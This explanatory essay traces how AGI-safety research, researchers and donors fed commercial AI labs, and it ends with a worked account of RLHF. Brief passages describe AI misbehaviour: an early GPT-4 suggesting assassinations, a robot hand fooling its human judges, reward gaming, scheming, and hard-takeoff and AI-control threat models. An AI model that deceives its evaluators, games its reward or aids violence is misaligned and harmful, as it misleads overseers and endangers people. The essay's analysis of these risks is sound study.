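# How research meant to make artificial general intelligence safe reaches commercial developers, and what can be done about it

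## The worry and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several organisations aim to make its arrival go well for humanity. Some try to build AGI and others only research how someone could build it safely; the term "benevolent-AGI project" covers both. These projects publish methods and train researchers, and some of their people go on to found companies. Developers with quite different aims read the same papers and hire from the same group of researchers. Work meant to improve safety can therefore make AI more powerful sooner, or more obedient to someone who means harm.

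Constitutional AI is one example. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, credits the technique to Anthropic, a company founded partly out of concern about large-scale AI risk. The technique changes one step of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. In constitutional AI, another AI makes the comparisons, following a set of written principles called the constitution. People still choose the principles but no longer have to make tens of thousands of separate judgements. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), models trained in this or similar ways are more harmless than models trained with RLHF alone, do better on some reasoning tasks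 and invent fewer facts.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used constitutional AI, a method published by a safety-minded competitor, to improve V3, a language model it released in December 2024. A simple program can check whether code runs or a sum is right, but it can't mark the answer to an open-ended request. For such requests, DeepSeek's engineers used V3's own votes on answers as feedback. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the method significantly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations, and it recommends this kind of feedback as a way for language models to improve themselves.

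Whether that was bad for the world depends on two further things. The first is whether DeepSeek takes less care than Anthropic over what it builds, and a better result in subjective evaluations is not evidence either way. The second is the counterfactual effect of Anthropic's publication, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If Anthropic had not published, DeepSeek might have worked out something similar a few months later, in which case publication only brought the improvement forward by those months. Most of the disputes in this subject depend on the counterfactual effect, which is much harder to observe than adoption. Adoption is easy to document because engineers cite what they use.

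Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developer or user intends, whether or not the intention is good. Capabilities are what a system can do, however anyone uses it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts one system as more capable than another if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well on average across a wider set. The principal, a term from the economics of delegation, is the person or organisation whose intentions the system follows.

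A developer and a user can want different things from a model, so whether it counts as aligned can depend on which of them is the principal. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users and only afterwards to be harmless. When a tester of the early version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, by name. Guest and colleagues point out that this version was in one sense more aligned than the later one. It did what the user asked, although OpenAI never intended to release it.

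### The friendliness asymmetry

The worry is older than today's language models. It developed around the Singularity Institute, a small research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for AGI that reliably acts in humanity's interests. To build it, a project needs a theory of intelligence, good enough to make the system think at all, and a theory of friendliness, good enough to give the system the right goals and preserve them while it improves itself. A project that does not care about friendliness needs only the theory of intelligence.

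Let I be the year in which the theory of intelligence is ready and F the year in which the theory of friendliness is ready. Unfriendly AGI becomes possible in year I, but friendly AGI becomes possible only once both theories are ready. If F comes after I, there is a period of F − I years in which anyone who builds AGI builds the dangerous kind. If a well-meaning group then publishes a result about intelligence that brings I forward by three years and leaves F unchanged, the dangerous period grows by three years. Careful projects can read the result too, but they still need the theory of friendliness before they can build AGI, while careless projects can go ahead without it. A result that advances both theories shortens the dangerous period only if it brings F forward by more years than it brings I forward.

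A commenter on the 2010 forum post *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry* recalled that Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, had described its task as to "discover differential equations before anyone else has discovered algebra". The post proposed a new approach to AI, and the commenter's point was that, if the approach was any good, posting it would add to public knowledge of algebra. Another reader objected that the task was absurd, since nobody reaches differential equations without algebra. The commenter then amended the wording to say that the institute had to reach differential equations before anyone unconcerned with friendliness discovered algebra. This conceded that a friendliness project has to do the intelligence work as well. Such a project will therefore hold knowledge that would help a careless builder.

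In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, debated strategy with three sceptics. Open Philanthropy published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky guessed that specifying the goals would be a tenth of the work on Friendly AI. The other nine tenths would go into building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard, so that its goals survived self-improvement. On that estimate, most of what a friendliness project learned would be about how to build AI. Muehlhauser saw a risk in publishing such work, because "you can use FAI knowledge to build AGI and somebody will do that".

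The sceptics disputed the division between the two theories. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that safety and competence might go together, because many of the mistakes that would make an AI dangerous would also stop it working. Yudkowsky agreed that the two were correlated, but said that safety requires competence and not the other way round. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned whether safety had to be built in from the start. He thought that the more technical safety research people do in advance, the later in a system's construction a developer can add the results.

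Steinhardt's point affects whether safety research should be shared. If safety has to be designed into a system from the start, published safety results will be of little use to a careless developer, who will use the parts about intelligence and ignore the rest. Yudkowsky held this view and never had much hope that giving a set of results to an arbitrary AGI project would make it safe. If developers can add safety late, publication can make careless projects less dangerous. Constitutional AI is added late, to a model that has already done most of its learning, and DeepSeek adopted it. That is evidence against the strong form of Yudkowsky's pessimism, at least for the systems of 2024. It does not show whether late additions will keep working in systems far more capable than their makers.

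The speed of the final steps mattered as much. Many people at the institute feared a "hard takeoff", a jump from the first AGI to vastly superhuman AI too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. The first project to finish would then decide the outcome, so it would be fatal if a careless project had a few years' lead. Yudkowsky told the sceptics he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, because civilisation could learn from those. Readers of the 2010 post also disagreed about hard takeoff. One found it absurd to worry that a forum article might help to end the world when the model of hard takeoff was still so vague. Another thought the author should keep the work unpublished and join a responsible group, which would probably share its own insights only after a long probation.

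Muehlhauser and Salamon turned the asymmetry into a general rule, which they called differential intellectual progress and defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this means that work on safety should outpace work on capability, so that people know how to build safe superhuman AI before they know how to build superhuman AI of any kind (F before I). Faster computers, more efficient algorithms, larger datasets and some discoveries in neuroscience count as risk-increasing unless matching work on safety accompanies them. Computer security, methods for confining an AI and research on its goals count as risk-reducing. The rule concerns the order of discoveries and does not require anyone to oppose AI research as such.

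The worry can extend to work outside AI, though. Amodei recalled Yudkowsky saying that even attempts to make science more honest might do harm, since better science would speed up AI more than Friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied that the argument was harder to make for scientific reform than for some other kinds of progress, but he did not reject the reasoning.

Despite these beliefs, the institute did not keep all its research secret. In early 2013 Muehlhauser said that it had to decide case by case, and that he and Yudkowsky would meet a few others the following week to discuss whether to publish one piece of research. They meant to discuss low-risk questions openly, and Yudkowsky was then writing a public series on open problems in Friendly AI. Muehlhauser also wanted to build relationships with the leading AGI researchers and give them whatever safety results the institute produced, while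 staying wary of information hazards (true information that does damage when it spreads). He did not expect the institute's own design to be ahead of anyone else's, and a group that expects to lose the race has a strong reason to help the likely winners be safe. MIRI moved to a much stricter policy in 2018.

Holden Karnofsky, the third of the sceptics and a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the argument for openness further. He thought the problem was too hard for any team Yudkowsky could assemble and wanted it to become a decentralised academic field on the scale of string theory. He also expected people to become careful and cooperative once they recognised a technology as dangerous, though he offered this as a hypothesis and asked for historical cases to test it. Yudkowsky replied that he could not picture a world in which everyone knew how to build Friendly AI but nobody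 had known how to build AGI five years earlier.

### Two senses of dual use

The Singularity Institute's argument was about knowledge of how to make machines intelligent. Constitutional AI is a method for making a model behave as its developer wants. Such methods create a different hazard, which the two-theory picture leaves out. Writers on the subject call both hazards "dual use", which can cause confusion.

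In the first sense of the term, which Guest and colleagues use, a dual-use result is a safety result that also helps someone build more capable systems. Any harm comes from speeding up development so that dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards do. This can happen even if every developer means well.

In the second sense of dual use, a result helps someone with harmful aims control a system. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment methods have no purpose of their own, and that whoever sets the values determines whether the result protects people or oppresses them. A company can write a constitution that tells a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and a government can use the same training with a different constitution to make a model refuse questions about a massacre. Their examples include DeepSeek's chatbot, which avoids discussing the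 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square and amplifies Chinese Communist Party positions on Taiwan. They do not want alignment research to stop, since they think it is necessary to prevent serious harm.

A result can be dual-use in one sense and not the other. A discovery about the inner workings of neural networks might lead to a better design without giving anybody more control over what a model says. A cheaper way of making a model obey a list of rules might add nothing to what the model can do and still help a censor. Constitutional AI is dual-use in both senses. The distinction also matters for remedies, because delaying publication until safeguards catch up may deal with a problem of speed but does little about a principal whose aims will be just as bad in five years.

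### Four problems and four routes

Guest and colleagues give the fullest account of how alignment work can backfire. They wrote for governments, international bodies and charitable foundations that might fund such work. They describe four problems, roughly in order of how much harm they expect from each.

The *relative progress problem* arises when an alignment effort advances capabilities more than it advances safeguards. It is the old concern about differential progress, restated for grantmakers.

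The *false sense of security problem* arises when an alignment effort leads regulators, developers or the public to think AI is safer than it is. In one early experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the human judges believed it had succeeded. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not use RLHF to tame its erratic Bing chatbot before release. The public saw a misaligned system, little harm followed, and RLHF might have failed on more capable successors.

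The *dangerous valley problem* is that an improvement in alignment can make a system safe enough for its developer to deploy while leaving it too risky for society.

The *bad principal problem* arises when an AI system's principal, the party it is meant to obey, wants to misuse it. A totalitarian government gains more from AI surveillance if the AI reliably obeys it. But when an ordinary customer wants to misuse the system, alignment with the developer makes misuse harder, because the system is more likely to refuse.

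Within the relative progress problem, Guest and colleagues distinguish four ways alignment work can speed up capabilities. The most direct is by making systems more useful. Customers value a better-aligned system more, and the income pays for training the next one. A visible success also draws rivals into the market. Useful systems also help engineers build their successors. In 2023 Guest and colleagues could say only that AI did this to some extent. It now does so a great deal more, which makes this route more important.

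Another route is insight, since research on how a network works, or why it fails, may happen to suggest a better way to build one. The paper suggests that this effect is probably not large, because many people already look for such improvements on purpose.

Money and computing power meant for safety can also end up in capabilities research. Applicants can present a project as safety work when it mainly advances capabilities, and funders will struggle to catch them because experts disagree about which projects count as safety. The risk is greatest in large programmes that define safety vaguely.

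The last route is increased interest in AI. Warning that AI could be catastrophic implies that it could be enormously powerful, and some listeners respond by trying to build it first. Guest and colleagues observe that concern about large-scale risk played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. They expect further warnings to add little to this interest, since the power of AI already receives much attention.

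Their doubts about insight and raised interest are both about whether the research changes what would otherwise have happened, and similar reasoning applies to usefulness. Companies have a strong incentive to make their products more useful and would do much of that alignment work anyway. A foundation that pays for it may only replace corporate spending. That wastes the foundation's money but doesn't speed up AI development, unless the company puts the savings into capabilities. The acceleration worth worrying about comes from work that improves companies' systems and that they would not have done, or would have done much later.

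Guest and colleagues still call alignment research extremely valuable and want many institutions to prioritise it. They are confident that funders can contain the four problems well enough for their support to be very beneficial overall. Their main advice is to favour projects that reduce large-scale risk the most for each increase in usefulness. Their candidates are research on honesty in AI systems, on detecting anomalous behaviour, and on deliberately creating small examples of misalignment for study. Some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with these choices.

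## How safety projects fed and became commercial AI companies

A research institute can keep every result secret and still speed up AI development. Its researchers can leave to start companies, and its donors can invest in them. Ambitious people who hear its warnings may decide that AGI is possible and that they should build it first. A reputation for caution also helps companies attract engineers and customers.

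Most projects to build benevolent AGI have been closed research institutes, open-source projects or mission-led companies (businesses whose stated purpose is to make AGI go well). Many of the same people have been involved in all three.

### The closed institute and the open project

The Singularity Institute affected industry largely through conversation. In May 2011 Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype and supported the institute, told Karnofsky that the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI at all. In the edited transcript of their conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn quotes Moshe Looks, Google's lead AGI developer, who had told a conference in Oxford that anyone building AI should listen to Yudkowsky.

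Karnofsky argued that if the institute had unique insights into AGI, it ought to be able to produce commercial by-products, such as better speech recognition or translation software. He expected these to bring in money and prestige and give the team a standard to meet. Tallinn replied that this was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to have some other use as well. Karnofsky had a point, since he could find little else to judge the institute by, but the evidence he asked for was useful AI, which a cautious institute has reason not to release.

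Amodei was also on the call and doubted that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei answered that the actions people associate with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. Critics now make much the same criticism of his own career.

By 2013 the institute was also running workshops and looking for technical people to attend them, according to the transcript Open Philanthropy published. Attendees could use what they learned elsewhere.

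The institute had earlier helped to found an open-source project, OpenCog, in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel played a leading part. It later preferred closed development. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) described how to continue open development. They thought it implausible that anyone could guarantee the behaviour of a mind far more capable than ours, so they looked for ways to make good behaviour more likely. Their methods include giving the system a stable hierarchy of goals and teaching it ethics in ways suited to each stage of its development. They also suggest building a community of AGIs with similar ethics, which could correct a member that went wrong. Goertzel and Pitt admit that this fails if that member improves itself too fast for the others to respond.

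Goertzel and Pitt present their preference for openness as an intuition, not a proof. They distrust elites who appoint themselves to decide for everyone, and they expect outsiders to find flaws in public code that a closed team would miss. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because someone can subvert the group's leaders or take the work by force, and a member can defect. The obvious danger of openness is that a malicious group could copy the code. Goertzel and Pitt reply that much dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorists make little use of it, because people who join such groups can seldom turn new science into working systems. The two concede that nobody can estimate how far this protection extends. It does not extend to companies, because a commercial developer with different aims has the engineers that a terrorist group lacks.

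The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made another case for open source, based on the risk of corruption. He argued that the public needs to see the design of AI because the people who design and manage it act as agents for all of humanity, whether or not the law recognises it, and the stakes will tempt them to abuse that position.

The last of Goertzel and Pitt's nine methods is to develop AGI sooner. They argue that turning an idea about AGI into a working system takes longer now than it will in ten years, because computers and programming tools keep improving. Serious work that starts early will therefore go slowly enough for ethical theory to keep up, while a late start would give careless developers enough computing power to rush. The argument depends on hardware improving at much the same rate whether or not anyone is building AGI, which was easier to believe in 2012, before AI companies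 became some of the chip industry's largest customers.

### "Someone other than Google"

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was the first major company to grow out of these circles. Hibbard mentions that one of its founders, Shane Legg, had debated provable friendliness with Yudkowsky on his blog. Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who made the first large investment, and Tallinn later bought a small stake. Google acquired DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in 2023. Yudkowsky's institute, which sold no products, thus helped fund what became Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind might have found other backers, so it is unknown how much the introductions mattered.

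Fear of Google's lead helped bring about OpenAI. A lawsuit between two of its founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, made many of their early emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. Musk was worried about DeepMind in particular, and wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

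Altman argued that somebody would build AGI regardless, and that his own group would handle it better than the current leader. Anyone who distrusts the leader can make the same argument, and each new competitor gives the leader a reason to hurry. Within about five years, some of OpenAI's own staff had come to a similar conclusion about OpenAI.

OpenAI's stated concern for humanity also helped it compete for people whose pay it could not match. It first offered its founding researchers salaries of $175,000, plus stock, while one person it hoped to recruit was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing massive counteroffers. He told Musk that everyone felt great and was saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI still raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day.

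### The case for giving AI to everyone

OpenAI's founders meant to make AI safe by spreading it widely. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone (quoted in Alexander, 2015, *Should AI Be Open?*). When Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr Evil, Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought the really bad case was a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI" (quoted in Greenspun,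 2023, *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*).

OpenAI's launch announcement did make safety a condition of distributing AI widely. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement on launch day with the wording that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

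Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought the plan was dangerous for much the same reason as the Singularity Institute: a careless project can run a published design immediately, while a careful one is still testing it. He thought careful developers could finish first only if the best researchers joined them, and that publication would remove this advantage and let the most careless person in the world set the pace.

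Alexander also asked which future the founders were trying to prevent. If AI improves slowly and stays controllable, competitors and governments can restrain a monopolist, as they did Microsoft. If it improves very fast and nobody can control it, there is no point in giving everyone a copy. If it improves very fast but obeys its user, a malicious user becomes a real danger, and nobody should give him the research. On this view, openness helps mainly in the mildest case, where the world needs it least. Much of the argument assumes a hard takeoff. AI has since improved very quickly, but over years and at several companies at once, which is closer to the world that OpenAI's founders had in mind. Alexander had granted that their model made most sense in that world.

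In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) suggested deciding separately whether to share each kind of information. Papers and data are less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a system from them alone. A developer could also publish the code that defines an AI's objective and withhold the code that pursues it. The public could then check the objective without being able to run the system.

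OpenAI's founders had already accepted part of the criticism in private. In January 2016 somebody wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world, and linked to Alexander's essay. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". The position was not a secret, since Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a milder version of it for *Wired* that March. But it differs a good deal from what Altman had told Levy, and the exchange suggests that openness was partly a way to attract researchers.

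The need for money then changed OpenAI more than the debate about openness did. According to OpenAI (2024), it had announced $1 billion in commitments, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 the founders realised that building AGI would take computing power costing billions of dollars a year, and late that year they and Musk decided to create a for-profit entity. Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The others refused, and he left in February 2018, saying that he would build a competitor within Tesla. OpenAI published this account in response to Musk's lawsuit, so it is one party's version. In October 2025 the for-profit became a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit. The directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside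 profit.

### Anthropic's promises and its structure

Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on OpenAI's early language models left to start Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both feared AI, were among its first investors. Tallinn had also been one of the first investors in DeepMind, and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

In March 2023 Anthropic said publicly that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had held back the first version of its model, Claude, the year before. It now competes to have the strongest model on the market. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains why he joined the company in late 2025. He reports some evidence that early investors thought it had committed to staying behind the most capable systems in existence. Carlsmith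 thinks the company's reluctance to speed up progress was genuine, because it took costly steps to act on it, and that other considerations later outweighed it. He says that if Anthropic did make and break a commitment, that is a reason to trust its other commitments less.

The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to guard its mission and whose trustees are supposed to elect a majority of the board. Commenters on Carlsmith's essay discussed whether investors could replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profit. One commenter wrote that the trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, so investors alone could not dismiss him. But a supermajority of voting shareholders could potentially amend the trust and then replace the board. If so, the safeguard depends on the large shareholders as well as the trustees.

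Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards as its models' capabilities become more dangerous. The policy is voluntary, and the company has revised it several times. Carlsmith thinks the possibility of such revisions shows the limits of relying on voluntary policies, especially as competition increases.

### What companies choose to study

A mission-led company might justify itself by doing safety research that nobody else would do. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to find out what such companies study. They searched a preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI for papers the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers that could help developers avoid large-scale accidents or misuse and that either appeared on a company's website or had a first author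 who worked at one of the companies. They sorted the 80 papers into eleven areas, assigning each to the one that fitted best.

| Research area | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train on human judgement even where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a network's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Make systems behave well on unusual inputs | 10 |
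| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and inhibit attempts to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make systems report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems with safety guarantees, such as formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of bad behaviour for study | 1 |
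| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern partly by incentives: research can protect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. RLHF, for example, makes a chatbot less likely to offend people and more likely to answer their questions well. They expected three areas to stay neglected (model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design) because they did not foresee companies gaining much more reason to pursue them. Guest, who also worked on this survey, and his colleagues had earlier recommended that outside funders support research on honesty and on small examples of misalignment. The survey found four papers in those two areas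 combined, which strengthens the recommendation.

The count misses a lot of research because companies do not publish everything. They may withhold results that would help competitors, or robustness research that would show attackers which defences to defeat. The count also does not measure how many people or how much computing power was behind the papers. It stops in July 2024, before researchers had seen much scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a developer did not intend) in real models. The last row in particular is out of date as a guide to demand, since some companies now sell tools for controlling untrusted AI.

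### Safety as a business

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, spent its early years under a charity's sponsorship and is now a public benefit corporation building products to monitor and control AI coding agents. *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), a personal post from within Apollo, argues that some tools can make AGI meaningfully safer and also earn a profit. Besides Apollo, its examples include Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools. Karnofsky had urged a similar approach on the Singularity Institute fifteen years earlier.

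The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that work on today's systems will carry over to AGI, which the post predicts on the view that AGI will be a scaled-up version of current models. The second is that the problems many customers pay to solve resemble the extreme ones. For example, better access controls that stop a malicious employee also help against a misaligned model. The post concedes that its argument should not convince anyone who thinks AGI safety requires a theoretical breakthrough.

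Operating for profit also lets safety work grow larger. The post predicts that AI systems will do more and more of the safety research, and estimates that an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing power for this work in 2026 or 2027. Investors can supply that much faster than most charities can. Computer security makes up 5–10 per cent of the IT market, so by analogy safety could become a very large industry if AI takes over much of the economy.

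Companies that sell safety products to AI developers risk "getting pulled sideways" into other work. Developers who buy safety evaluations also want capability evaluations and training environments, and they pay more for those. A monitor built to catch dangerous behaviour can also help a customer analyse capabilities. The post concedes that, for almost every such choice, someone could argue that the profitable option will help safety in the long run, and its author worries about being misled by such an argument.

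The post argues that safety businesses need help even if safety is profitable, because the market does not yet exist and would take years to form unaided, and because people who understand extreme risks will build better tools. It does not weigh a drawback of creating the market sooner. A good monitor can give companies the confidence to deploy agents they would otherwise have held back, and the income from those agents pays for stronger ones. One commenter on the post welcomed this effect, arguing that more reliable and controllable AI is worth more and so attracts investment in alignment. Guest and colleagues described the same effect as a way that safety work can accelerate AI development, by making AI more useful. The effect is an advantage only if the products reduce extreme risk by more than the extra deployment increases it, and nobody has measured this.

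### The dispute over working at AI companies

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that safety researchers who join DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic do more harm than good. According to Ellen, safety methods cannot catch up while other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies sell them, and research on dangerous capabilities can inspire people to build those capabilities. Competition changes safety researchers' jobs too. Anthropic has pitched investors a model ten times more capable, and managers can move safety researchers to work they never signed up for. Finally, Ellen describes "safety-washing", in which looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and market its products.

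If the first reason is right, it counts against most technical safety research, wherever it is done. The others are about companies, and they led Ellen to argue with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists jobs at AI companies. Ellen complained that some of these jobs helped the companies scale commercially. 80,000 Hours removed one listing but defended its policy, saying that even a non-safety role at such a company can be the best step for some readers. Another reader asked whether these recommendations lend a charity's good name to the companies, which would be a transfer of reputation without any research.

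A commenter on Ellen's post gave the standard reply, that the companies will probably develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with or without safety-minded staff. If safety-minded people turn the jobs down, less skilled and less worried people will take them, and the safety-washing will continue. The commenter added that beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, so people who keep warning that the technology could kill everyone may eventually persuade their colleagues. Even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking, the commenter thought, because colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist more easily than a worried engineer. Ellen answered that this treats a collective decision as an individual one. If the whole community stopped endorsing the companies, the public would notice, and Ellen would rather the companies were staffed by less talented people who looked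 less trustworthy.

The replacement argument, that someone else would have done the same work, is strongest for an ordinary vacancy and weakest for a founder. In September 2025 Ellen wrote about Anthropic's founders, describing its leading researchers as "moderate accelerationists" who had real safety concerns and sped up AI anyway. At OpenAI, Amodei and several future Anthropic colleagues had scaled up the models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Ellen disputes that others would soon have done the same. Citing the journalist Karen Hao's reporting, Ellen notes that even after GPT-3, Google's leaders declined a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only when ChatGPT alarmed them. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward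 by at least a few years.

Ellen presents this as a one-sided case, and the figure is only a guess. Still, the history weakens the claim that somebody else was about to do it, though it does not show that nobody would have. Google had invented the transformer, the network design that the GPT models use, and some of its researchers wanted to scale it up.

80,000 Hours has raised another possible defence of moving early, similar to the one Goertzel and Pitt made in 2012. If AI progress is slow while computing power keeps growing, the eventual jump in AI capabilities may be larger and more dangerous. Ellen replies that computing power does not grow independently of AI progress, because AI companies were buying chips faster than Nvidia, the main supplier, could make them.

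Carlsmith gives the fullest reply from someone who took the job. He concedes that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in speeding up capabilities. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He still judges Anthropic good for the world in expectation, though with less confidence than he would like. His reason is that a careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models and share the results, show the public when models behave alarmingly, set good industry norms, and support regulation or a pause with unusual credibility.

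There is some evidence that such a company can change what others do. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and DeepMind adopted similar policies. Ellen counts this against Anthropic, arguing that voluntary policies let companies set their own limits and put off binding rules.

Carlsmith also prefers the present to a world in which Anthropic does not exist. But he adds that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead, and that the company may already be absorbing too much of the field's talent. He needs Anthropic's approval for public writing about his work there. One reader thought the essay amounted to a case for refusing the job and wanted him to campaign for an international treaty. Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost. He thinks a time may come when it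 should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

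## Training on human feedback: from safety method to commercial product

RLHF is the most disputed case of a safety method that became a commercial product. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who worried about misaligned AI developed it from 2017, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led much of the work at OpenAI, defended it against the charge that it had brought dangerous AI closer. His main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many safety researchers publish. The two eventually stated their disagreement in dollars and weeks, so readers can see where they differ.

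### How the training works

RLHF is useful when people can recognise a good answer but cannot write down a rule for producing one. Suppose a language model has to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It writes answer A in short, friendly sentences and answer B in the style of an encyclopaedia, and a human rater picks A.

RLHF's second model, the reward model, stands in for the raters, who could not affordably judge every answer produced in training. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

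P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A gap in reward works like a gap in chess ratings, which predicts how often one player will beat another. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a comparison that A won, this means reducing

loss = −ln P(A preferred)

Suppose the reward model first gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 2. It predicts a 27 per cent chance that the rater will pick A, and because the rater did pick A, the loss is 1.31. If training changes the rewards to 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted chance rises to 73 per cent and the loss falls to 0.31. The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both would change neither.

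A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model is reliable only on text like the text its raters saw, and it may give a high score to something bizarre. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

adjusted reward = r(A) − β × ln(new probability of A ÷ old probability of A)

The number β sets how strict the penalty is. If β is 0.1 and training has made answer A, which has a reward of 2, twenty times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, which leaves 1.7. A strange answer with a reward of 2.4 that has become 20,000 times as likely incurs a penalty of 0.99, which leaves 1.41. The penalty therefore weakens the incentive to make the strange answer even more likely, although the reward model scores it higher than A.

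### From backflips to summaries

The modern form of the method comes from a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They gave two reasons for the work. First, a system trained on a crude, hand-written reward may satisfy the reward without doing what its designer wanted, a problem they linked to wider fears about misaligned AI. Second, many useful tasks have no clear reward function, so a way around the problem would let machine learning be applied to more of them, which gave the method commercial promise from the start.

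Christiano and colleagues had raters watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more uneven, even with 5,500 comparisons. The price mattered most. For one Atari game, the researchers estimated that the human labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

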